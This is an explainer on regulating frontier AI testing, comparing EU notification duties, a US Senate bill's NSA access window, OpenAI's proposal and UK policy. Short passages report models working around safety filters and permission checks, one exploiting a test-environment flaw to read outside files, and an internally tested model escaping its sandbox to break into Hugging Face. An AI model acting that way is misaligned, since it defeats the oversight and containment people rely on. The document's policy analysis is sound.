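# Testing frontier AI before release or investigating it afterward: mandatory testing windows and post-market access powers

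## How a frontier model is tested and released

Governments are deciding whether to require developers of frontier AI models to give a regulator access to their models before release. The alternative is to leave the release decision to developers and let the regulator examine and restrict models only once they are on the market.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and do many other kinds of task, that is among the most capable of its time. Laws define frontier models by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do in tests. A model is released when it first becomes available to people outside its developer. Those people may be a few selected partners or the whole public, so anyone writing a rule has to specify which. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards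 are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account.

### From training to general availability

Developers first pre-train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model for use, alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specification. A regulator could step in before there is a finished model to test, because the developer knows the size of a training run in advance and a law can require it to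 report the run.

Claude Mythos 5.1, which the US company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, illustrates the later steps. Developers report their tests of a model in a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, the company saved checkpoints (versions of the model at particular stages of training) and evaluated several of them. It also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In its final judgement of the risk, it considered both the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints.

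The choice of version mattered in the biology tests because the ordinary version tended to refuse, which made it look less capable than it was. The specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model therefore generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means using tools, prompts or further training to draw out a model's full ability. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic judged the earlier checkpoint representative of the final model. A regulator testing at this point would have to judge this for itself or rely on the company's judgement.

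Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It also gave outside testers a version of the model with refusal training, a version without it, or both, and considered their findings when it decided to launch. One tester was METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research.

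By then Anthropic's own staff were using the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, for real work and no longer just as an experiment. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the ones customers get. They may read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that appear to have been used internally before their public release.

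Regulators have trouble monitoring a model while only its developer uses it, because a model without customers produces no complaints, press reports or outside research. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, rules differed on whether any duty applied this early: California and New York asked for quarterly summaries about internal use, while a US federal bill could not be enforced until a model left the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that even the rules that cover internal use leave open what a developer must disclose about it. A testing window that opens four weeks before release may therefore begin after the developer has started using the model.

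On 1 September Anthropic released the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations, at first in the life sciences and "in the near future" in cybersecurity. Anthropic had released the previous model of this class the same way, with Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to an older, weaker model instead of answering them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

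When a developer releases a model in stages, first to a small group of partners and later to everyone, a regulator has several more chances to step in: before the first partner gets access, between partner access and public release, or whenever the developer lifts a safeguard for a new group of users. Lifting a safeguard doesn't technically create a new model, because the weights stay the same, so a law that refers only to "releasing a model" would probably not cover it.

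### What a tester can see

How much testers can find depends heavily on what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies what developers can provide by access to the model, information about it, and time.

The ordinary API, the interface through which any customer's software sends prompts and receives answers, gives testers the shallowest access. A tester with only this access sees the product as an attacker would, which is useful for judging safeguards. But it is a poor way to measure the model's ability, because the filters hide what the model can do and limits on the number of requests may leave the tester with too few runs for reliable statistics.

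Developers can also use the same interface to give testers the helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints, a switch that turns the filters off, or the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates before its answer. The chain of thought helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. All of this is still "black-box" access, since the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and no number of prompts can cover everything a user might type.

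"Grey-box" access also lets a tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data, to see whether a dangerous ability comes back once the refusals are gone. The tester may also read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send prompts would need 10,000 tries on average to see it once, while one who has the probabilities can estimate the rate directly.

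A tester with "white-box" access can inspect and alter the model's internal states and train it towards any objective. This comes closest to having the weights themselves, and it can expose hidden behaviour that prompting misses. It also makes the model easier to steal or reconstruct, although testers can do much of the work on the developer's servers without the weights leaving them. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Anyone can do it on an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published.

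Testers can use a developer's internal documents to decide which abilities to look for, based on a description of the training data, and to judge from the developer's own test reports whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Details of the filters help them decide where to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given government testers such details, including known vulnerabilities. Documents cannot replace access, however. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, which is very hard to find by prompting even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

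Testers with deeper access must also take more precautions. A helpful-only model is dangerous if people who would misuse it gain access, and the test environment has to be secure. One of Anthropic's outside partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident.

### The public bodies involved

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

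Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. CAISI is the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which goes back to a 2023 executive order, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts. It tests models before and after release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

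The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency and also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its expertise is directly relevant to the voluntary tests of models' hacking ability that the Trump administration finalised in August 2026 (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It oversees developers' legal duties, whereas UK AISI and CAISI depend largely on developers' cooperation.

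### Why the timing is hard to settle

Developers release frontier models in quick succession. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A regulator that took 20 business days before each launch would have spent about eight of the 22 weeks between the first and third launches testing this one line of models. If all five of CAISI's partners released models at the same pace, CAISI would be running about two such tests at any given time. Exempting minor updates would reduce the number of tests, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor. Version numbers are a poor guide, since Fable 5.1 outperformed Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests.

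Developers also change models after release by fine-tuning them, connecting them to new tools and rewriting their filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an announcement of a change to Fable 5's biology safeguards, meant to block fewer harmless requests. After a change like that, earlier tests of what the weights can do may still be roughly valid, but earlier tests of the safeguards are not, because they measured the old version.

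The timing of tests matters more for open-weight models. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use, quickly add a filter or switch it off. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for copies other people hold, and users can train the safeguards away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. They conclude that tests before an open-weight release should trigger concern at a lower level of dangerous ability than for a closed one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped produce the framework. Openness also has benefits, including allowing any researcher or regulator to examine the full model without asking permission.

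### Notice, access, response and consent

"Pre-release testing" can refer to four different legal demands, and Mythos 5.1 makes a convenient example for telling them apart.

Under a duty of notice, Anthropic would have had to tell a regulator before 1 September that the model existed or was about to be released. The regulator could then have prepared, and perhaps read the company's own test results, but it could not have run any tests.

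A duty of access would have required Anthropic to give the regulator access to the model. With a window of 20 business days, testing would have started on 4 August, possibly on a checkpoint that differed from the final version. Anthropic could still have released the model on 1 September, whatever the testers found. Such a law also has to specify the kind of access required, since an ordinary customer account might satisfy a loosely worded duty.

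Once there are findings, the developer has a duty to respond by fixing the problem, tightening a safeguard, or explaining in writing why it is going ahead anyway. The developer still makes the decision, but a court or legislature can later examine the record of it. How much this duty achieves depends on whether people can agree on which findings are serious, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus.

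Under a consent requirement, also called approval, licensing or preclearance, a developer cannot release a model until a public body agrees. The law must also settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Keeping the model blocked can let a slow or understaffed regulator delay a harmless model indefinitely, while automatic approval may release a dangerous model that the regulator never examined.

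Lawmakers can combine these demands in almost any way. A law could require consent based on documents alone, or it could require access to the model without obliging the developer to respond to the testers' findings.

A regulator with post-market powers may be able to demand internal documents, test a helpful-only version of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Some laws also allow emergency orders that temporarily suspend or restrict a model after a finding of imminent serious risk. A regulator with these powers can end up with the same access as one that tests before release, and more power than one that can test a model but not block it. But it gets that access and power on the day of release at the earliest, and often only after something has gone wrong. By then, people outside the company are already using the model or have downloaded it.

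## Duties to notify a regulator before release

A duty of advance notification requires a developer to tell a regulator that it is training a frontier model, has one, or is about to release one. The duty gives the regulator information but no access to the model.

The main benefit of early notice is that it gives the regulator time to prepare. With five months' notice, it can reserve testers and computing power for the right weeks, recruit a virologist if the training data contain a lot of biology, ask for the developer's test plans, or seek access under whatever agreement or power it has. A week leaves time for little more than reading what the developer sent. Over a year, the notices also show how many models are coming, which the regulator needs to know when it requests a budget. The regulator can also often prove that a developer failed to notify it without testing the model.

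### What a drafter has to decide

A notification law must specify what triggers the duty to notify. Regulators increasingly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model requires compute, developers can estimate the amount beforehand, and others can verify it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists these among the properties that make compute an attractive trigger.

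Researchers disagree about which operations to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large pre-training run, to avoid measuring again after every refinement, though it accepts that post-training can greatly raise a model's capabilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The wider count covers more models, but a developer may not know the total until late in the project.

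A capability trigger is closer to what people worry about, but a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, so the notice comes late. The trigger also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a developer that doesn't find the capability doesn't have to notify the regulator.

The law could instead require notice when training starts, when the developer plans a release, or both. Notice at the start of training comes early, but the developer may not yet know what the model will be able to do or when it will come out. Notice of a planned release gives the regulator the date it needs for scheduling, but doesn't cover models that the company never releases.

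*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests what an early notice could contain: the expected start and end of training, the expected compute, and a description of the training data, including how much of it is biological sequence data. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so the paper separates what developers could publish from what they might tell only trusted parties such as their home governments. A regulator planning tests would also want to know the intended release date and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. A registry, which US Senator Mark Warner's bill includes, is another way to collect such information.

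Finally, the law has to define what counts as a new model. Requiring notice of every update would send the regulator more notices than it can handle, but if only a new pre-training run counts, a developer can improve a model considerably without notifying the regulator.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. According to the current text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must give notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will.

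Because of those last words, a developer may have to notify before training begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it. The European Commission (2025) tells developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period for notification begins.

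The estimate isn't hard to make. One of the Commission's methods is:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed, and U the average share of that speed the developer achieves. In one worked example, the Commission assumes chips capable of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 50 per cent of that speed. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over two days. Frontier training runs take far longer, so a developer planning one knows that it will pass the threshold. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30 per cent.

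A notice sent at the start of pre-training may reach the regulator long before release. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). A notice at the start of pre-training would have come even earlier.

The notice can contain very little information. Under the guidelines, it should include in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer calculated it. The guidelines don't list a release date, a description of the training data or any test results. A regulator could therefore learn six months before release that a large model is coming and still not know when to have its testers ready.

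To avoid having its model classified as posing systemic risk, a developer must argue that the model is an exception and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because it classifies a model by its risk before any mitigation. The developer's other duties continue while the Commission decides. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and may fine the company.

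The Commission adopted a narrower definition of a new model than it had proposed in its draft guidelines. Any changes a developer makes to its own model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, count as part of the same model and require no new notice. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft would have treated a developer's own modification as a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute or, for a systemic-risk model, if it significantly changed the risk. In the final text, the one-third test applies only to companies that modify someone else's model.

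### When the safety report arrives

Under the Code of Practice, the detailed account of a model's risks comes much later. The deadlines are reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition. Signatories promise to confirm a safety framework, the company's general procedure for judging and reducing risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access to the framework within five business days of confirmation. The Model Report, which covers the particular model and includes the test results and the reasons for going ahead, is due only by the time the developer places the model on the market.

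The developer can miss even that date by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing any material change in the wider risk landscape. The full test results can therefore arrive about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

An invented example shows how far apart the documents can fall.

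| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Developer settles on a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing yet |
| 25 January | Last day for the Article 52 notice | Compute estimate and method |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the safety framework | The framework, by 1 March |
| 1 July | Release | Model Report, or an interim version |
| About 22 July | End of the permitted delay | Full Model Report |

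In this example, the AI Office has more than five months' warning but may see no test results until release day. The framework fills part of that gap by including signatories' estimates of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached so far. That forecast is probably more useful than a compute figure to a regulator deciding which specialists to hire.

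### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

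The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It gave the government no right to test a model or block its release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

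The American reports would have included plans and test results, which the Article 52 notice lacks. But a president could end the American duty by signing an order, whereas the EU would have to amend a statute to end its own.

### Models that notification can miss

A developer could train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, and so make it very good at breaking into computer systems. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small one may stay well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would then have no duty to notify, since under the guidelines only the compute thresholds trigger the notice. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk, using criteria such as capability tests, the number of users and access to tools, but it has to find the model without the developer's help. The American threshold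 for biological data was an attempt to close this kind of gap in one field. A legislature could add similar thresholds for other fields, but for each one someone would have to work out in advance which narrow skills are dangerous.

Post-training can also make a model far more capable while adding little to its compute total. A developer whose model starts below the threshold must keep counting, because fine-tuning and generating private training data add to that total. If the model is already above the threshold, the developer does not have to file a second Article 52 notice. The Code of Practice is stronger here, since signatories must complete an updated risk assessment and Model Report before they release a deliberate change that undermines the earlier safety case. But they have another five business days to show the AI Office the report, and companies outside the Code have made no such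 commitment. When another company modifies the model, the one-third test can miss large changes in capability. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly changed what the models could do.

It is legally unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap and points to an incident in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model being tested internally escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the other side, the Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General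 Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the view that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Pistillo proposes a middle position, in which the Act covers internal use but not the testing that precedes it, or systems the company built and uses solely for scientific research. On that reading, the Hugging Face incident might still fall outside the Act.

The uncertainty matters less for a model the company intends to sell. The developer should notify the regulator before pre-training such a model, so the regulator already knows about it when staff begin using it. A company that trains a model purely to speed up its own research could plausibly tell the regulator nothing. Legislators who want to know about such models should expressly make the start of training or first internal use a trigger for notification. According to 虎嗅网, an Illinois law names development as a trigger,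 although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still apply at deployment.

A notification duty is harder still to enforce against a surprise open-weight release from abroad. The AI Act applies wherever the developer is based, and uploading a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. According to the Act's preamble, early notice matters most for open-source models because compliance is harder to secure after release. But a foreign developer with no European business has little to fear from a fine, and a recall would come too late.

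The model may also be too small to trigger the duty. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, before the EU duty applied. DeepSeek's technical report says the underlying base model has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Multiplying these two figures together and then by six, a common approximation of training compute, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. For releases like this one, a regulator has to monitor new models itself and be ready to download and test them on the day they appear.

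### Is notice without testers just paperwork?

Critics object that notifying an agency protects nobody if the agency has no one able to test the model. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave this worry some support in 2025. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they praised the AI Office's staff but called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that the staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

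Defenders of notification reply that an agency can do useful work before it has a laboratory. In its first year without enforcement powers, the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about their risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can now also demand access to a model, but a regulator needs to know that a model exists before it can ask for anything. Notices also help with recruitment, since a finance ministry is more likely to pay for testers when it can see how many models are coming.

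The reply makes a convincing case for a notification duty, but a much less convincing one for relying on that duty alone. Notification puts almost no burden on a developer, at least in the EU's version, and little on the regulator. But if an agency still has no testers when the model is ready, it has gained only a few months' warning of a model it cannot examine. Requiring a second notice at least a month before release, stating the release date and form of release, would improve Article 52 with little extra effort. The AI Office would need staff free during that month to make use of the notice.

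## Mandatory testing windows without a power to block

A mandatory testing window gives a regulator access to a model for a fixed period before release, so the regulator can run the model rather than just know it is coming. Lawmakers can require a window and still leave the release decision to the developer.

The most detailed legal text of this kind is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Warner's office justifies the bill by citing models that find and exploit severe software flaws on their own, faster than people can. The office believed only a few known models could do this and wanted a testing law in place as more models caught up. The office describes the bill as creating mandatory testing led by the NSA.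 That slightly overstates it, since developers would have to provide access but the NSA would have no express duty to test every model it receives.

### Which models the bill covers

The bill applies to any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It has no compute threshold, so it would cover a small model that was trained to imitate a larger one and is very good at hacking. The EU's notification duty can miss such a model. Safeguards wouldn't exempt a model either, because someone could modify it to comply with dangerous requests it had refused.

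The same words make the definition very broad. Developers can fine-tune many capable models for hacking or biology, and the bill sets no limit on how much modification counts. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, the standards agency, would have to narrow the definition by working out which capabilities are dangerous enough to qualify. Five government bodies, including the NSA and the Treasury, would choose some of its members. The others would be outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers.

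The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, but the board would have no deadline for writing its criteria, and the testing provisions do not delay the start of the access duty. Read literally, the bill would require developers to hand over models that meet criteria the board had not yet written. A developer could contest having to register its model, but the bill provides no procedure for contesting the access duty.

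### What the NSA receives

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would get access at least 21 calendar days before the developer introduces a covered model "into interstate or foreign commerce". The section's title refers to public release, but commerce is broader. Selling access to ten selected partners is commerce, so in a staged release the window would probably have to come before the first stage. Internal deployment probably doesn't count, so staff could use the model for months before the NSA got access.

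Access includes the weights, configuration files and software needed to run the model. With the weights, the NSA could do the white-box testing that, as far as Charnock and colleagues knew, no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model. The handover would also put copies of several companies' most valuable files in one place. The bill sets no deadline for deleting the copies, so the NSA could presumably continue testing after release.

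The NSA would also run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could see, before release, how a model affects their systems. Outside researchers could use it, with some limits on what they publish, and so could other federal agencies if they covered the cost. The test-bed may be the most useful part of the bill, because a water company can fix a flaw in its own network whatever the developer decides.

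The NSA's director would then share "relevant guidance" with the developer on threats to the model and ways foreign actors could use it to attack infrastructure, develop weapons or improve surveillance. The developer would not have to follow the guidance or reply to it, and nobody would have to publish the findings.

### Penalties and the seven-day cure

NIST would also keep a public registry of frontier models, and developers would have to register a model before releasing it. However, the bill sets a fine only for breaking the access duty, not for failing to register.

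The fine for failing to give the NSA access is odd because its size depends on how quickly the agency writes guidance that developers don't have to follow. A developer that releases a covered model without giving the required access owes at least $100,000 for every day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. If it releases the model on 1 July and hands over the weights on 10 July, the fines continue until the guidance arrives, and the NSA has no deadline for writing it. A developer that gives 21 days' access and then releases without waiting for guidance owes nothing, because it has met the access requirement.

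At the minimum rate, a year of fines comes to $36.5 million, which is not much for a frontier developer. Withdrawing the model would probably hurt more. Before starting an enforcement action, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to comply, which requires showing that it has both withdrawn the model and given the NSA access, so handing over the weights late isn't enough. On a strict reading, the developer would then have to wait another 21 days before putting the model back on sale.

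The cure also creates a loophole. A developer that withdraws its model within the seven days appears to escape the fine entirely, so it could launch without warning, sell until the notice came and then comply. A developer that publishes its weights can't properly cure a violation, because other people keep their copies. But it might not have to keep paying the fine, which counts only days when a model "controlled by that person" is available, because it could argue that it no longer controls the copies.

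The law firm King & Spalding wrote in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### When the deadline expires

The bill has no rule for a test that is unfinished on day 21. King & Spalding lists this among the bill's gaps, along with the lack of any process for disputes over results and any explanation of how companies would take part in a classified review. The developer's only duty is to give access 21 days before release, so it can release the model on schedule even if testing is unfinished. The NSA can then finish the test and send the company its guidance after customers have started using the model.

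OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes release after the deadline an explicit rule. OpenAI wrote the proposals, as its announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), confirms, and it is one of the companies whose models the government would test. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a copy under the same title with comments by Khan (2026), many of them critical.

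OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

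Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when the agency has the most models to test. If CAISI had staff for two evaluations and four developers submitted models in the same month, two models could be released untested without anyone breaking the law. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main shortage to be of experts rather than computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and AI companies can pay experts more than the agency can.

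OpenAI's wording could also let a developer release a model after causing the delay itself. It allows release when CAISI is late because of staff, hardware "or other constraints", which could include a developer sending documents late or providing an interface that keeps failing. A law could address this by starting the testing window only once access works and pausing it whenever the developer has yet to answer a request.

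Khan suggests either funding CAISI for the number of models it will have to test, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension would give testers time to finish, but it would also give the regulator a small power to block, because it could stop a release until the extension ended. A single 14-day extension, for which the regulator had to give written reasons, would delay a release by two weeks at most. OpenAI's default of automatic release avoids any such power, and Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim.

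Another OpenAI proposal would give developers some reason to help CAISI finish its tests. It would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer whose test was unfinished when the window closed could still sell to the public but might lose government customers.

### A release calendar

How much a window delays a release depends on how much work the developer still has to do when testers get the model. For example, a hypothetical developer plans to release a model on 1 July. It finishes pre-training on 18 April and begins post-training. By 24 May it has a usable checkpoint, which its staff start working with. The final weights are ready on 14 June. The developer spends the last 17 days on its own final evaluations, outside testing, filters and the system card.

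The table compares the 21 days in Warner's bill, the 30-day maximum for voluntary US testing under Executive Order 14409, and a hypothetical 90 days.

| Window | Latest start for a 1 July release | What the developer has by then | Earliest release if testers must have the final weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 10 June | A late checkpoint, four days before the final weights | 5 July |
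| 30 days | 1 June | The 24 May checkpoint or a slightly newer one | 14 July |
| 90 days | 2 April | An unfinished pre-training run | 12 September |

The calculation behind the last column is simple:

delay = max(0, W − R)

W is the length of the window, and R is the number of days the developer would have needed anyway between handing over the model and releasing it. If testing starts with the final weights, R is 17, and the three windows delay release by 4, 13 and 73 days. If the law lets testers start with the 24 May checkpoint, R rises to 38, so the two shorter windows cause no delay and the 90-day window delays release by 52 days.

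Lawmakers therefore have to decide which version of the model to test as well as how long the window lasts. Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time, but testers may miss abilities that appear during the rest of post-training. S.5061 has no rule on checkpoints and doesn't define when an updated model needs a new window, whereas OpenAI at least calls for clear thresholds for repeating an evaluation.

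Under the 21-day rule, government testers would work on the late checkpoint while the developer finished post-training and then tuned the filters. Both sides could use the same test reports and the same version without safeguards. Some of the developer's engineers would have to help the NSA run the model while the company was also preparing the launch.

The schedule also leaves developers little time to fix problems. Suppose the testers report on 24 June that a model has a serious hacking ability. With a week left, the developer can tighten a filter or restrict access to selected customers, but it probably can't retrain the model and test it again. A law could require testers to report preliminary findings halfway through the window, which would give the developer at least ten days to respond without moving the release date.

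### Britain's promised law

A government can enforce dates like these only if it has authority over the developers. Enforcement is harder for Britain because most companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China.

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would use a "statutory code" to make developers share safety test data with the government and its AI institute, according to UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024). Sharing test data is a weaker duty than giving access to the model. Labour won the election, but IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that a later list of the government's planned laws included no AI bill.

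By December 2026 the government had turned against the idea. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Reynolds worried that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. That same week the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm.

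UK AISI therefore still depends on goodwill, and in the autumn of 2026 it seems to have come close to losing its access. According to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed the request. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that the government had been working with developers and Washington to "retain access", but announced no legal power to demand it. The institute was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

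The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers voluntary cooperation inadequate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when public and company safety assessments differ. According to Constantin, the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

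Byrne is right about the legal power, but that power may not achieve much. If a British window applied only to release in Britain, a developer could launch in America first and in Britain three weeks later. UK AISI would then be testing a model that was already public, while British users waited for it. But under the government's approach, a request from Washington could end the institute's access, and Britain would have no legal claim to it. A British law would be most likely to work if the United States had a similar one and allowed its companies to share models with allies. Otherwise, Reynolds's concern about losing access is reasonable.

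### Can information change what developers do?

Even a government that can compel access has to explain why testing would matter when developers can ignore the results. The case for these windows rests on four premises:

1. Government testers sometimes find serious problems that the developer missed or underestimated.
2. Their findings reach people who can make the developer pay for ignoring them.
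3. The developer foresees this while it can still change the model or its release plans.
4. The expected cost is higher than the cost of fixing the problem or waiting.

If all four hold, the developer will act without an order.

The first premise is plausible. OpenAI's framework points out that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. Khan agrees these are real assets but adds that CAISI would need security clearances and arrangements with other agencies that do not yet exist in usable form.

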